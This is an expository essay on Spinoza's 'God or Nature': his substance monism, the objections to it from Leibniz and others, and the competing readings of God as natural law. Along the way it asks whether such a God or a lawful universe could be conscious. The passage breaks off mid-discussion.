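# Spinoza's God or Nature, and Whether a Lawful Universe Could Be Conscious

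## Spinoza's vocabulary and the meanings of "conscious"

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) held that only one thing exists in its own right, and that "God" and "Nature" are two names for it. Rocks, people and thoughts are all states of that one thing. Many readers take him to mean that God is simply the sum of the laws of nature, and they wonder whether such a God could be aware of anything. This raises one question about what Spinoza believed and another, independent of him, about whether a lawful universe could be conscious. Both depend on a few terms that Spinoza uses in unusual senses, and on the word "conscious", which has more than one meaning.

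Spinoza grew up in Amsterdam's Portuguese-Jewish community, whose families had fled the Inquisition, and as a young man he helped run his father's import business. On 27 July 1656 the community expelled him. The writ, which BCcampus' *Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677)* reprints in part, curses him at length for "evil opinions and acts" without naming one. Edwin Curley's introduction to *A Spinoza Reader* (1994) reports a clue from the Inquisition's files. In 1659 a monk who had met Spinoza in Amsterdam told the authorities in Madrid that Spinoza and a fellow exile said they were expelled because they denied that the law of Moses was the true one, thought that no soul outlives its body, and granted God's existence only "philosophically". It is still unclear what "philosophically" meant here. Spinoza later made his living as a lens-grinder (Stetter 2021, *Spinoza*) and died in The Hague at forty-four.

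Two of Spinoza's books matter here, the *Theological-Political Treatise* and the *Ethics*. In the *Treatise*, which he published anonymously in 1670, he defends freedom of thought and attacks belief in miracles and the picture of God as a lawgiver whom people can disobey. Curley suggests that Spinoza meant it partly to prepare readers for the *Ethics*, his main work, which his friends published only after his death in 1677. The *Ethics* follows the model of Euclid's geometry, starting from definitions and axioms and proving numbered propositions from them. Spinoza adds corollaries and notes called scholia, where he argues in ordinary prose. Scholars cite the book by part and number, so E1p11 is Part 1, Proposition 11, and a further "d" or "s" marks the demonstration or the scholium. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza*, many early readers found the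 definitions and assumptions unobjectionable but were horrified by what he derived from them. The form makes his conclusions harder for such readers to dismiss, because anyone who rejects one has to find the premise or step that went wrong.

### Substance, mode, attribute, God

A substance, for Spinoza, is "that which is in itself, and is conceived through itself" (E1def3). It depends on nothing else in order to exist, and one can understand it without bringing in the idea of anything else. A mode falls short on both counts: it exists in something other than itself, and one has to understand it through that other thing (E1def5). The usual illustration is a wrinkle in a rug. Without the rug there is no wrinkle, and nobody could grasp what a wrinkle is without some idea of a rug, or at least of a surface that folds. The rug gets on perfectly well without the wrinkle. (The comparison stops there,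 since a rug is no substance in Spinoza's sense either.)

Lin (2013), in *The Principle of Sufficient Reason in Spinoza*, takes "in" to mean inherence, the relation of a property or state to the thing that has it, rather than location. He also notes that Spinoza uses "mode" in two senses, for a way that a thing is, such as being wrinkled, and for the thing itself in so far as it is that way. In the second sense, a wrinkle is the carpet in so far as it is warped, and Peter is God in so far as God, to use Lin's verb, "Peter-izes". This makes the doctrine less odd than the bald statement that Peter is a property. Spinoza applies "mode" more widely than Descartes, who would have counted a cat as a substance and its colour and softness as modes. Spinoza argues that there can be only one substance, so he counts the cat as a mode too. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the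 one substance is a single space, furry and orange in some regions and hard and brown in others. When a cat crosses the room, successive regions turn furry and orange.

Curley has denied that modes are properties of substance, though most interpreters now think they are. The dispute matters because if modes inhere in God, then a person's toothache is in some sense a state of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baruch Spinoza* raises the question of whether God therefore feels the pain.

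An attribute is what the intellect perceives "as constituting the essence of substance" (E1def4). More loosely, it is one of the basic ways of being, and of being intelligible. We know two of them, extension (being spread out in space, as bodies are) and thought. Scholars still disagree about what Spinoza meant, and the Cambridge Spinoza Lexicon's entry *Attribute* (2024) describes the level of agreement as astonishingly low. Much of the disagreement is over one Latin word in the definition, *tanquam*, which can mean "as" or "as if". If it means "as if", the attributes only seem to make up God's essence, and to call God a thinking thing is to describe how God looks to an intellect. If it means "as", God really is a thinking thing. Stetter reports that most interpreters now find the "as if" reading unattractive, because it leaves substance beyond anyone's understanding, but that its opponents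 have not settled the argument. The "as" reading is safer to work with, and it makes the question of God's consciousness more significant.

Spinoza, finally, defines God as "a being absolutely infinite", a substance with infinite attributes, each of which expresses an eternal and infinite essence (E1def6). Such a being lacks no attribute, whereas something infinite only in its own kind can lack others. Endless space, for example, would be infinite as space, but one could still deny that it thinks. The definition includes no will or purposes, and in the scholium to E1p15 Spinoza rejects the idea that God is like a man, with a body and a mind and subject to passions. We therefore cannot work out whether this God is conscious by starting with a divine person and taking features away.

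The phrase "God or Nature" (*Deus sive Natura*) appears late in Spinoza's *Ethics*, twice in the preface to Part 4 and twice in the proof of Proposition 4 of that part (E4p4d). The Latin *sive* joins two names for the same thing. In the preface, Spinoza argues against purposes in nature. He says God or Nature acts by the same necessity by which it exists, and since it does not exist for the sake of any end, it does not act for one either. In the proof, he says that a human being's power to stay in existence is part of the infinite power of God or Nature. "Nature" in these passages includes thought as well as the physical world, and elsewhere Spinoza uses the word both for the active cause of things and for everything that follows from that cause. His friends left "or Nature" out of the Dutch edition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to fear of how ordinary readers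 would react.

### Two rules about explanation

Spinoza allows no brute facts about what exists. In his second proof of God's existence (E1p11), he says that there must be a cause or reason why anything exists or does not exist. A square circle cannot exist because its nature contains a contradiction. Whether a particular triangle exists depends on the wider order of physical things. Spinoza had already applied the idea to numbers in a note to E1p8. If exactly twenty men exist, something outside the definition of a man must explain why there are not more or fewer, because the definition does not include that number.

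Leibniz later named this demand the principle of sufficient reason. Lin points out that Spinoza states it outright only once in the *Ethics*, in the proof in E1p11, but also finds it implicit in the axioms, for instance in the axiom that whatever cannot be conceived through another thing must be conceived through itself (E1a2). Interpreters disagree about its scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) contrasts Michael Della Rocca, who reads it as covering every fact, with interpreters who limit it to facts about existence and non-existence. Even the narrow version is strong enough here, because it requires that if there are experiences in nature, something must explain them, and if God has none, something must explain that too.

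The other rule is that nothing physical can explain anything mental, or the reverse. Commentators call this the attribute barrier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) traces it to the definition of substance. A substance is self-sufficient, so whatever constitutes its essence must be self-sufficient too, and each attribute must therefore be conceived through itself (E1p10). The same restriction applies to modes, so understanding a thought requires the concept of thought and never that of extension (E2p6d). Since Spinoza also holds that knowing an effect depends on knowing its cause (E1a4), the barrier rules out causation between the mental and the physical as well as explanation. On this view, an intention to threaten someone does not explain the shaking of a fist, and an injury does not explain the pain.

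Hardly anyone talks that way, and the doctrine is hard to believe at first. But Spinoza thinks that a mind and its body are the same thing, conceived under two attributes (E2p7s), so the doctrine does not imply two separate worlds. It is also unclear whether he follows his own rule. To explain how human minds differ from other minds, he tells the reader to look at the human body (E2p13s), which seems to be the kind of explanation he has forbidden.

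If the rule stands, two popular arguments about a conscious universe fail. We cannot infer that the universe is conscious from its physical complexity, or rule out its consciousness merely because nothing in physics would produce it. The reason for either conclusion would have to lie within thought.

### Three senses of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block gave the standard warning about the word "conscious" in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). He called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and argued that people reason from premises about one thing called "consciousness" to conclusions about another.

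Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a headache or smell smoke. Block concedes that he can only point to it, not define it without circularity. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action and for report. Block gives report the least weight because he wants to include chimpanzees. In a later revision, *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, he requires that the content actually be broadcast for these uses, not just available. Self-consciousness requires a subject to have a concept of itself and to apply that concept to itself.

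In Block's example, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his account you were hearing it all along, so you had the experience before noon. But you were not using the noise in your reasoning, and it would not have occurred to you to shut the window. At noon you gain access. If you then think "I have been hearing that for an hour", you are applying the concept of yourself to your own state, which merely noticing the drill did not require.

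*Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary published in reply to Block's article, denies that the drill example shows phenomenal consciousness occurring without access consciousness, and holds that on some readings "phenomenal" and "access" refer to the same phenomenon. The example does depend on memory, because your only evidence of having heard the drill at half past eleven is what you seem to recall at noon. It is therefore weak evidence that experience ever occurs without access, though it better supports the claim that whether a mind has experience and whether it has access are separate questions.

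Block invented a case that is more useful for thinking about an all-knowing being. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some guess well above chance about what is there. Block imagines a patient who knows, without being prompted to guess, that there is an X on the left, but has no visual experience of it. He doubts that any such patient exists. But if the idea makes sense, a mind could in principle know a great many truths this way, perhaps every truth, so proving that God knows everything would not prove that God experiences anything. Block also separates experience from self-consciousness, which means that a God without a self might still feel. He notes that dogs treat their mirror images as strangers and may have no concept of self, but that nobody should deny they feel pain.

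Spinoza drew none of these distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* mostly leaves them to today's philosophers because the writers of the period were still sketching the concept. The chapter *Spinoza’s Non‐Theory of Non‐Consciousness* counts relatively few places in the *Ethics* where he uses the language of consciousness. In one of them, the preface to Part 4, he says that people are conscious of their actions and appetites but ignorant of the causes. The sentence makes sense whether he means that people feel their appetites, can report them, or know them as their own. Interpreters who want a theory from him often start with his "ideas of ideas", which are ideas whose objects are other ideas, but anyone who sorts the result under Block's headings is reconstructing Spinoza's view rather than reporting it.

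Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether Spinoza's God thinks. Spinoza says so, and makes thought one of God's attributes, but we still have to work out what he means by it. The second is whether Spinoza's God is conscious. That does not follow from the fact that God thinks, and it needs a separate answer for each sense of "conscious". The third is whether the laws of nature, or the universe as a whole, could be conscious. Spinoza's authority carries no weight on this question, because the universe could be conscious or not whether or not he is right about substance. Laws and the universe are also different candidates, since the universe is at least the sort of thing that has states, and it is much less obvious that the law of gravitation is.

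## The argument that only one substance exists

Spinoza's proof that God is the only substance (E1p14) takes a few lines. Most of the work comes in the thirteen propositions before it. Cut down to what the conclusion needs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Distinct things must differ either in their attributes or in their modes (E1p4).
2. No two substances share an attribute (E1p5).
3. No substance can produce another (E1p6).
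4. A substance therefore exists by its own nature (E1p7).
5. God, the substance with every attribute, exists (E1p11).
6. Any further substance would share an attribute with God, which E1p5 forbids, so there is none (E1p14).

In *Spinoza's argument for substance monism*, Stetter adds a premise that Spinoza leaves unstated, namely that every substance has at least one attribute. This is hard to dispute, since a substance without attributes would have no essence. The argument is then valid, so anyone who believes in many substances has to reject one of its premises. Critics usually challenge E1p5 or E1p11.

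### The support for each step

E1p4 rests on the axiom that everything is either in itself or in something else (E1a1). It follows that only substances, with their attributes, and modes exist outside the intellect, so nothing else could distinguish two things. Spinoza assumes that distinct things must differ in some way, a principle that philosophers now call the identity of indiscernibles. Stetter notes that Della Rocca derives this principle from the principle of sufficient reason, since nothing could explain why two things alike in every respect were two and not one.

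In E1p5, Spinoza argues that no two substances can share an attribute. If two substances shared the attribute of extension, he says, a difference in attributes could not distinguish them, because then they would not share one. A difference in modes could not distinguish them either. A substance is prior to its modes (E1p1), so we must put the modes aside to consider it truly, and then nothing is left to distinguish the two.

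Crane and Sandler (2005), in *Identity and Distinction in Spinoza's Ethics*, use a point from Descartes to defend putting the modes aside against the objection that two extended things must be distinct if one is round and the other square. Two modes are distinct in the required sense only if they belong to distinct substances, so we would have to know already that there were two substances before we could use the modes to show it. This seems right. Regions of a single space can differ in the same way, so these differences are not evidence of a second substance.

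It follows that one substance cannot produce another (E1p6). Substances with no attribute in common have nothing in common (E1p2), so we cannot understand one through the other. Knowing an effect depends on knowing its cause, so neither can cause the other (E1p3). Spinoza also gives a shorter proof that does not use E1p5. If something else had produced a substance, we would have to understand the substance through that cause, and then it would not be a substance.

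The argument first runs into trouble at E1p7, where Spinoza infers that a substance must be its own cause, and so that its essence involves existence, because nothing outside it can produce it. Stetter objects that if nothing outside a substance can produce it, there might equally be no substances. To rule this out, Spinoza needs either his rule that non-existence also requires a reason or the fact that something exists, which he brings in later.

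He then gives four arguments for God's existence at E1p11. The shortest is that God is a substance, and by E1p7 a substance cannot fail to exist. Another is that God exists because nothing inside or outside God's nature could prevent it. The other two treat being able to exist as a power. One is that it would be absurd if finite things, which do exist, had more of this power than an absolutely infinite being. The other is that the more reality a thing's nature has, the more power it has to exist, so an absolutely infinite being exists absolutely.

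These are ontological arguments, meaning that they infer God's existence from what God is, though one of them also uses the fact that we exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Spinoza avoids the two most criticized features of Anselm's and Descartes's versions, which are starting from our idea of God and treating existence as one of a list of perfections. Stetter identifies a different weakness in Spinoza's shortest argument. If the definition of God only stipulates what the word means, nothing follows about what exists, but if it states a fact about a real thing, it assumes what Spinoza is trying to prove.

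### Leibniz's objection to E1p5

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz read the *Ethics* soon after it appeared and wrote critical notes on it in 1678. He did not mean to publish them, which Lee Rice, introducing *Extracts from Spinoza's Opera Posthuma*, takes as some sign of their sincerity. *Il manoscritto leibniziano «Ad Ethicam»* reports that Leibniz found a "paralogism", or faulty reasoning, in the proof of E1p5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he raised the objection with Spinoza in person. The two did meet in 1676, but the written objection dates from the year after Spinoza's death.

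Suppose substance A has the attributes *c* and *d*, and substance B has *d* and *e*. They share *d* but differ because A has *c* and B does not. Spinoza says that two substances that differ in their attributes cannot share one, but this holds only if they differ in *all* their attributes, or if each has just one. He cannot say that each has just one, because his God has every attribute.

The objection also applies to E1p14. Suppose that God has attributes *c*, *d* and *e*, and that another substance has only *d*. The two share an attribute, but *c* and *e* still distinguish God from the other substance. Spinoza needs to rule out such a pair, and the identity of indiscernibles does not do so.

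Curley suggests, in a note to his translation of Spinoza's *Ethics*, that at this stage Spinoza is assuming, as Descartes did, that each substance has a single attribute constituting its nature. This assumption makes the proof of E1p5 defensible. Cortés (2024) likewise defends the proposition partly by reading it in light of Descartes's doctrine of the principal attribute. But if E1p5 covers only substances with one attribute, Spinoza has no right to apply it to God nine propositions later, even though that is its whole purpose.

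Crane and Sandler have a better reply. They argue that for Spinoza each attribute expresses the *complete* essence of its substance, and that no essence belongs to two things. Since *d* is an attribute of both A and B, it expresses the complete essence of each. So A and B have the same essence, and they are one substance. Stetter answers Leibniz in much the same way. Della Rocca appeals to the attribute barrier, an answer the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls plausible. If we had to mention *c* to say which of the substances with *d* we meant, then *d* would not be enough by itself to conceive A, but an attribute is supposed to be enough.

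Leibniz could respond that *d* is only part of what A is. The disagreement is then about whether an attribute gives all of a substance's essence or only part of it. Spinoza says that we can conceive an infinite being by attending to thought alone (E2p1s), which favours the first view. Crane and Sandler admit, however, that many scholars take God's essence to be some combination of all the attributes. They also have to use passages that come after E1p5, though they say none of these depends on it. So Leibniz is right about the proof as Spinoza printed it, but it can be repaired by adding a premise about attributes.

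### A substance with only one attribute

Another objection accepts E1p5 and uses it to argue against God's existence. Imagine a substance X whose only attribute is extension. By E1p7, X exists, and by E1p5, no other substance can have extension. But God by definition has every attribute, including extension, so God does not exist.

This objection uses only Spinoza's own premises, and his first proof at E1p11 does not answer it, because E1p7 applies to every substance, not just God. *Spinoza's Monism* (Charlton 1981) sets out the reasoning in four steps, which makes the gap easy to see. The proof goes from the claim that existence belongs to the nature of any substance to the claim that it belongs to the nature of a substance with all possible attributes. The same inference would work for any other substance one could define.

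Don Garrett, who raised the problem in 1979, replied to it by arguing that X is a contradiction in terms, like a square circle. In *Spinoza and the Problem of Other Substances*, Barry answers that no contradiction follows from the definition of X alone, and that Spinoza himself allows for things infinite only in their own kind. Della Rocca argues that X's lack of thought would be a brute fact, because the attribute barrier prevents extension from explaining it. Barry replies that the barrier also prevents extension from explaining why a substance *has* thought as well, so it leaves open whether the attributes all belong to one substance or are spread over many. Lin argues that nothing could prevent God from existing, but this fails in the same way, since nothing could prevent X from existing either.

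Barry compares this to being told that you cannot board a subway car because it is full. Even if that is true, you still want to know why the other passengers got on first. Spinoza likewise needs a reason why God takes priority over X.

Spinoza answers that God has more reality. The more reality a thing has, the more attributes belong to it (E1p9), and the more power it has to exist (E1p11s). He develops this in letters of 1666 to the mathematician Johannes Hudde, who had asked why there could not be several self-sufficient beings, one extended and another thinking. Spinoza concedes that lacking thought is not a defect in extension. Barry compares this to a person's lack of wings, which is not a defect in the way a missing eye is. X has everything that belongs to its nature, so in that respect it is as complete as God. But far more follows from God's nature than from X's, and Spinoza treats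 this greater power as a reason for existing. He tells Hudde that if a being with less power can exist by its own sufficiency, a being with more power must all the more.

This breaks the tie if one accepts that having more reality is a reason to exist. Barry thinks Spinoza cannot derive that principle from the principle of sufficient reason, and treats it as basic. Stetter finds it odd if taken literally, since it suggests that merely possible substances compete to exist and the strongest wins. He reads it as a figurative statement of the law that whatever has one attribute has them all. But Hudde was asking why anyone should believe such a law, which this reading does not explain.

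Barry takes a further difficulty from Alan Donagan. A world with a separate substance for each attribute would contain everything that Spinoza's world contains, so it is unclear why it would have less reality. Barry replies that in God's case everything follows from one definition, while a collection of separate substances needs a definition for each member. He compares God's nature to shape in general, of which a square is one specific form. But while squares and circles are obviously kinds of shape, it is not at all obvious that thought and extension are kinds of one thing, which is exactly what Donagan doubts.

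In *Except God, no substance can be conceived*, Noorloos instead returns to Garrett's view that X is inconceivable. To define X you have to say "extension *and no other attribute*", but Spinoza holds that definitions must be affirmative. The negative clause also makes us conceive X partly through attributes it does not have, and no substance can be conceived that way. If we drop the clause, the definition becomes "the substance that has extension", and that substance could be God. So anyone who proves that an extended substance exists has proved the existence of God under one description.

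This reading fits the text well, since Spinoza says outright that no substance except God can be conceived (E1p14). But it assumes that a substance's definition must state whatever the substance lacks. Descartes could define mind as thinking substance, with no negative clause, and add as a separate fact that minds are not extended. Spinoza would ask what explains that fact, so the argument would again depend on which facts need explaining.

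### Can one substance have several attributes?

All of this assumes that a being with many attributes is possible. Each attribute must be conceived through itself (E1p10), which is half of the definition of a substance. Descartes drew the natural conclusion that thinking things and extended things are distinct substances, since we can clearly understand thought and extension each without the other. Spinoza accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows (E1p10s). His reasons are that the attributes have always been in substance together, that none of them produced another, and that a thing with more reality should have more attributes. These reasons show at most that the combination is not absurd, and they do not explain what unites the attributes in one substance.

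Subjectivists, who take the "as if" reading of Spinoza's definition of an attribute, solve the problem by denying that there is any real plurality in substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Theory of Attributes* traces this view to Hegel and to the historian Harry Wolfson. On this view, substance in itself is simple, and our finite minds project thought and extension onto it. But Spinoza says that the human mind has adequate knowledge of God's essence (E2p47), and in several places he identifies God with God's attributes.

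Objectivists take the "as" reading, and their strongest evidence is the infinite intellect, which has only true ideas. If even that intellect conceives thought and extension as distinct, the distinction cannot be a human mistake. But objectivists must then explain how distinct attributes can belong to one substance. Martial Gueroult made God a kind of super-substance composed of one-attribute substances, which is hard to reconcile with a God who has no parts. Curley compares the attributes to the numbers that together make up a number line. Della Rocca's account is the simplest. A woman may hate the village spy without hating her brother, even though her brother is the spy, because whether she hates him depends on how she thinks of him. Similarly, the essence of a single substance is thought when we conceive the substance in one way and extension when we conceive it in another.

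The choice between these accounts also affects the dispute with Leibniz. If God's essence is a collection, as Curley holds, then *d* can belong to two different collections, and A and B are possible. If each attribute is the whole essence under one description, as Della Rocca holds, then a substance that shares one attribute with God shares all of them. Spinoza's argument needs something like Della Rocca's reading, which is some reason to think Spinoza held that view but not a reason to think it is true.

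### Whatever is, is in God

Spinoza moves directly from E1p14 to E1p15, which states that whatever is, is in God, and that nothing can be or be conceived without God. Everything is either a substance or a mode, modes need a substance, and God is the only substance. Bodies are therefore in God too. Spinoza expected readers to object, because bodies have parts and God was supposed to be indivisible. He replies that we can divide water in so far as it is water, but not in so far as it is extended substance (E1p15s). If the parts of matter were really separate things, one of them could vanish while the rest stayed exactly where they were, leaving a vacuum. Those who deny that a vacuum is possible, as Descartes did, should therefore agree that matter has no really separate parts.

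The more serious objection concerns the word "in". Descartes had already conceded that, strictly speaking, only God depends on nothing else, though he still called creatures substances in a weaker sense, so much of E1p14 was less shocking than it sounds. *Leibniz on Spinoza's Concept of Substance* (Hart, 1982) quotes Leibniz's complaint that some things may be in themselves without being conceived through themselves. Leibniz meant created substances, which exist in their own right but which we understand through God. Hart answers for Spinoza that anything that depends on God is not truly in itself, and is therefore a mode. That answer assumes that whatever depends on a cause is in it, but a child depends on its parents for its existence without being a state of them.

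A reader might accept E1p5 but deny that a definition can establish that anything exists. This reader still knows from experience that there are bodies and thoughts. If dependent things must ultimately belong to something that is not dependent, then there is an extended substance and a thinking substance, and by E1p5 there is exactly one of each. Every body is a mode of the extended substance, and every mind is a mode of the thinking one. This conclusion is still remarkable, and it needs no ontological argument. Jonathan Schaffer's modern monism, on which the whole cosmos is more basic than its parts, does not need one either. A reader who sides with Leibniz on E1p5 cannot reach even the conclusion that there is one substance of each kind, because there could then be any number of them.

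Without E1p11, the argument does not establish that the thing that thinks and the thing that is spread out in space are one substance, or that this substance exists necessarily. E1p14 then shows only that if a substance with every attribute exists, there is no other. Thought and extension might belong to two different substances, and the physical universe might have no thought in it at all.

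## Nature as God, and God as the laws of nature

When Spinoza calls God "Nature", he might mean the sum of all things, including thoughts. He might instead mean the cause that produces them, or the order they follow, which we would now call the laws of nature. Anyone who summarises him as holding that God is the totality of natural laws has chosen the third meaning, often without noticing the other two. The choice matters for whether God could be conscious, because it is much stranger to think of a law as a mind than to think of a cause or a world as one.

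### The two sides of Nature

Spinoza draws his own distinction in a note to E1p29, using two Latin terms from medieval philosophy. *Natura naturans*, "naturing Nature", is what is in itself and conceived through itself, which is how he defines substance. He explains it as the attributes, or God "insofar as he is considered as a free cause". *Natura naturata*, "natured Nature", is whatever follows from the necessity of God's nature, which means all the modes. For Spinoza, a free thing is one that acts from its own nature alone, with nothing outside to compel it (E1def7). This does not imply choice, and he holds that God could not have produced things in any other way (E1p33).

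Stones, stars and human thoughts all belong to natura naturata, as do the infinite modes, which follow from an attribute. Spinoza says little about the infinite modes, but when the mathematician Tschirnhaus asked through a friend for examples, Spinoza gave three (Letter 64): "absolutely infinite intellect" under thought, "motion and rest" under extension, and "the face of the whole universe", which varies in infinitely many ways and yet stays the same.

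Scholars disagree about whether God is both sides of Nature or only the active side, *natura naturans*. Curley identifies God with *natura naturans* and treats everything else as God's effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more likely that God is both. Melamed, in *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Substance* (2009), argues for the same conclusion from a note by Spinoza that seems to favour Curley's reading. Spinoza writes there that *natura naturans* is God *insofar as* he is a free cause, which leaves room for God to be something else in another respect.

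That is weak evidence by itself, but Melamed has better evidence in the proof of E1p28. There Spinoza has to explain how an eternal and infinite God can cause things that are finite and come and go. He answers that a finite thing follows from God "insofar as it is modified by a modification which is finite". When one billiard ball moves another, the cause is God, considered as the first ball. Natura naturans is not finite, so in this respect God must be natura naturata. Without a step like this, Spinoza could not say that God causes finite things.

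It does not follow that God is the sum of things. Spinoza holds that parts come before the whole they make up, both in nature and in our knowledge (Letter 35), and that God comes before everything else in both ways (E2p10s). So a stone cannot be a part of God. Melamed thinks this is why Spinoza classed finite things as modes. A mode is in its substance without being a piece of it, as a wrinkle is in a rug.

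Spinoza's Nature is also more than matter. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society, warned Spinoza that many readers of the *Theological-Political Treatise* thought he had confused God with Nature. Spinoza replied that they were quite mistaken if by "Nature" they meant a kind of mass or corporeal matter (Letter 73). He did not deny identifying God with Nature. In the same letter he wrote that all things are in God and move in God, a view he said he shared with the apostle Paul.

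### Laws as God's decrees

The best evidence for reading God as the order of laws comes from the *Treatise*. In chapter 3, Spinoza says that the universal laws of nature are only another name for God's eternal decrees, so saying that something happens by natural law means the same as saying that God ordains it. He identifies God's help with the fixed order of nature, working through people's own powers or through outside circumstances.

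Spinoza argues in chapter 4 that God's will and God's understanding are the same thing, and that we separate them only in our own thinking. We say that God understands the nature of a triangle when we consider it as an eternal truth, and that God decreed it when we consider that this truth depends on God's nature alone. Nobody can disobey such a decree as they could a king's, because it is a necessary truth, like the fact that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. In Spinoza's reading of the story of Adam, God revealed that eating the fruit would do Adam harm, and Adam mistook this fact about consequences for a prohibition because he did not understand why it was true.

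Spinoza applies this in chapter 6, *Of Miracles*. He complains that ordinary believers imagine two separate powers, God's like a king's and nature's a sort of force, and suppose that each is idle while the other acts. He argues instead that the laws of nature follow from the necessity and perfection of God's own nature. If God caused an event that broke one of these laws, he would be acting against his own nature, which Spinoza considers absurd. So "miracle" can only mean an event whose natural cause the witnesses, or the writer who reported it, could not explain. Spinoza therefore explains biblical events by natural causes. On his reading, God's rainbow is sunlight refracted and reflected in drops of water, and the sea opened for the Israelites because a strong east wind blew all night, a detail that appears in Exodus itself.

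Spinoza also thinks a real miracle would be bad evidence for God. He argues that we can be sure God exists only by inferring it from ideas that no power could overturn, and an event contrary to nature would cast doubt even on those ideas. A miracle is also a limited event, so we could infer from it only a cause more powerful than the effect, not an infinite one. The laws of nature are better evidence because they extend to infinitely many things and never change.

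Spinoza goes further in the chapter, saying that nature's power is God's power and that God's power is God's very essence. If nature's power also consists in its laws, it seems to follow that God is the laws. Curley relies on these chapters and on the preface to Part 3 of the *Ethics*, where Spinoza says that nature's power of acting is everywhere the same, "i.e., the laws and rules of nature" are everywhere the same. Melamed answers that the "i.e." may equate only the sameness of the power with the sameness of the laws. He adds that identifying divine *law* with natural *law* does not identify God with either. This seems right, since Spinoza says that the laws follow from God's nature, and in the *Ethics* he counts whatever follows from God's nature as natura naturata.

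In §101 of the earlier, unfinished *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, Spinoza writes more specifically of "fixed and eternal things" and of the laws "inscribed in" them, according to which all singular things come to be. He says these fixed things are themselves singular, but will be like universals to us because they are present everywhere. Interpreters disagree about whether he means the attributes or the infinite modes. On either reading, he distinguishes the laws from the things in which they are inscribed.

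### Curley's nomological reading

Curley turned these scattered remarks into a systematic interpretation in *Spinoza's Metaphysics* (1969) and *Behind the Geometrical Method* (1988). Scholars call it the nomological reading, from the Greek word for law. According to Meshelski's *Infinite Modes*, it builds on Stuart Hampshire's suggestion that Spinoza's "ideas" include what we would call assertions or propositions. Curley describes Spinoza's world as a set of general and particular facts. An attribute corresponds to the most basic laws in its domain, such as the basic laws of physics for extension. The infinite modes correspond to the less general laws that follow from these, and finite modes to particular facts. On this account, God is Nature understood as "the most general principles of order exemplified by things", not as the totality of things.

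In the appendix to Part 1, Spinoza gives the example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. People who believe in divine purposes say that God sent it. If you answer that the wind was blowing, they ask why it blew just then. You explain that the sea had begun to toss the day before, and that a friend had invited the man. They keep asking for the causes of causes until you give up and appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

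Suppose the roof is five metres high. Near the earth's surface, an object that starts from rest falls ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. The stone therefore reaches the street after about one second, at about ten metres per second. (The physics is a modern stand-in, since Newton published his law of gravitation ten years after Spinoza died.) The formula follows from more general laws, given the mass and size of the earth. But we cannot derive from the formula or those laws alone that any stone fell in that street on that day, because they hold for every street and every day. We also need an earlier event, the gust that loosened the stone. To derive the gust, we need the state of the weather before it, and so on back without end.

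Spinoza's propositions have the same structure. Whatever follows from the absolute nature of an attribute is infinite and eternal (E1p21), and so is whatever follows from one of these infinite modes (E1p22). Infinite modes arise in no other way (E1p23). So we can never derive a finite thing, such as a stone, from God's nature alone. A finite thing exists and acts only because another finite thing determines it to, which is itself determined by another, and so on without end (E1p28). On Curley's reading, Spinoza needs both orders of causes because general laws entail only further general laws, and we cannot derive a particular event from them without a particular starting point. The main attraction of this reading is that it gives a simple explanation of some very obscure propositions.

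Identifying God with the laws of nature alone is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's claims that everything follows from God's nature (E1p16) and that nothing could have been otherwise (E1p33). The laws of motion are compatible with a history in which the wind dropped and the man lived, so if God were only the laws, nothing in God would rule that history out. A defender can reply that the gust was necessary given the weather, and the weather given what came before it. But this doesn't explain why the whole series exists rather than a different one, and Spinoza demands a reason for whatever exists. Either the series follows from God's nature, which must then contain more than general laws, or Spinoza's necessity is weaker than he suggests.

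### Bayle's objection

Curley also wanted to defend Spinoza against the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, who attacked him in a long article in the *Historical and Critical Dictionary* of 1697. Bayle took Spinoza to mean that all things are states of God, and called this "the most monstrous hypothesis that could be imagined". In his best-known example, Bayle said that on Spinoza's principles it is wrong to say that the Germans have killed ten thousand Turks, unless one means that God modified into Germans has killed God modified into ten thousand Turks.

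The joke reflects several objections. One is that God would have contradictory properties. In Melamed's example, if Napoleon loves honey and Josephine hates it, and both are modes of God, then God both loves and hates honey at the same time. Another is that God would constantly change as things come and go, although Spinoza calls God immutable. Bayle also objected that God would be both the agent and the victim of every crime. Curley adds that stones and people are the wrong sort of thing to be states of anything. We can say of a rug that it is wrinkled, but it is hard to know what it would mean to say a person *of* something.

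Curley concludes that Spinoza did not mean this. On his reading, calling Napoleon a mode of God means only that God causes him. The war then no longer poses a problem, because one army kills another in accordance with the laws of nature, and God is not fighting on either side.

Bayle had already considered a defence of this kind. In the second edition of the *Dictionary*, he imagined someone replying that Spinoza refused to call creatures substances only because they depend on God as their cause. In that case, Bayle said, Spinoza was perfectly orthodox and deserved blame only for taking so much trouble to reach a view that everyone knows. The joke does not quite apply to Curley's reading, since no orthodox Christian thought that God was a set of laws. But it raises a fair question about why Spinoza's contemporaries found him so shocking.

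### Melamed's case for inherence

Melamed agrees with Bayle about what Spinoza meant but denies that it is absurd. His most persuasive argument concerns E1p18, where Spinoza says that God is the immanent and not the transitive cause of all things. An immanent cause has its effects in itself, while a transitive cause has them outside itself. In his proof, Spinoza argues first that all things are in God and then, as a separate step, that God causes them. If "in God" only meant "caused by God", the second step would repeat the first. Worse, a transitive cause would not cause its own effects, since they are not in it.

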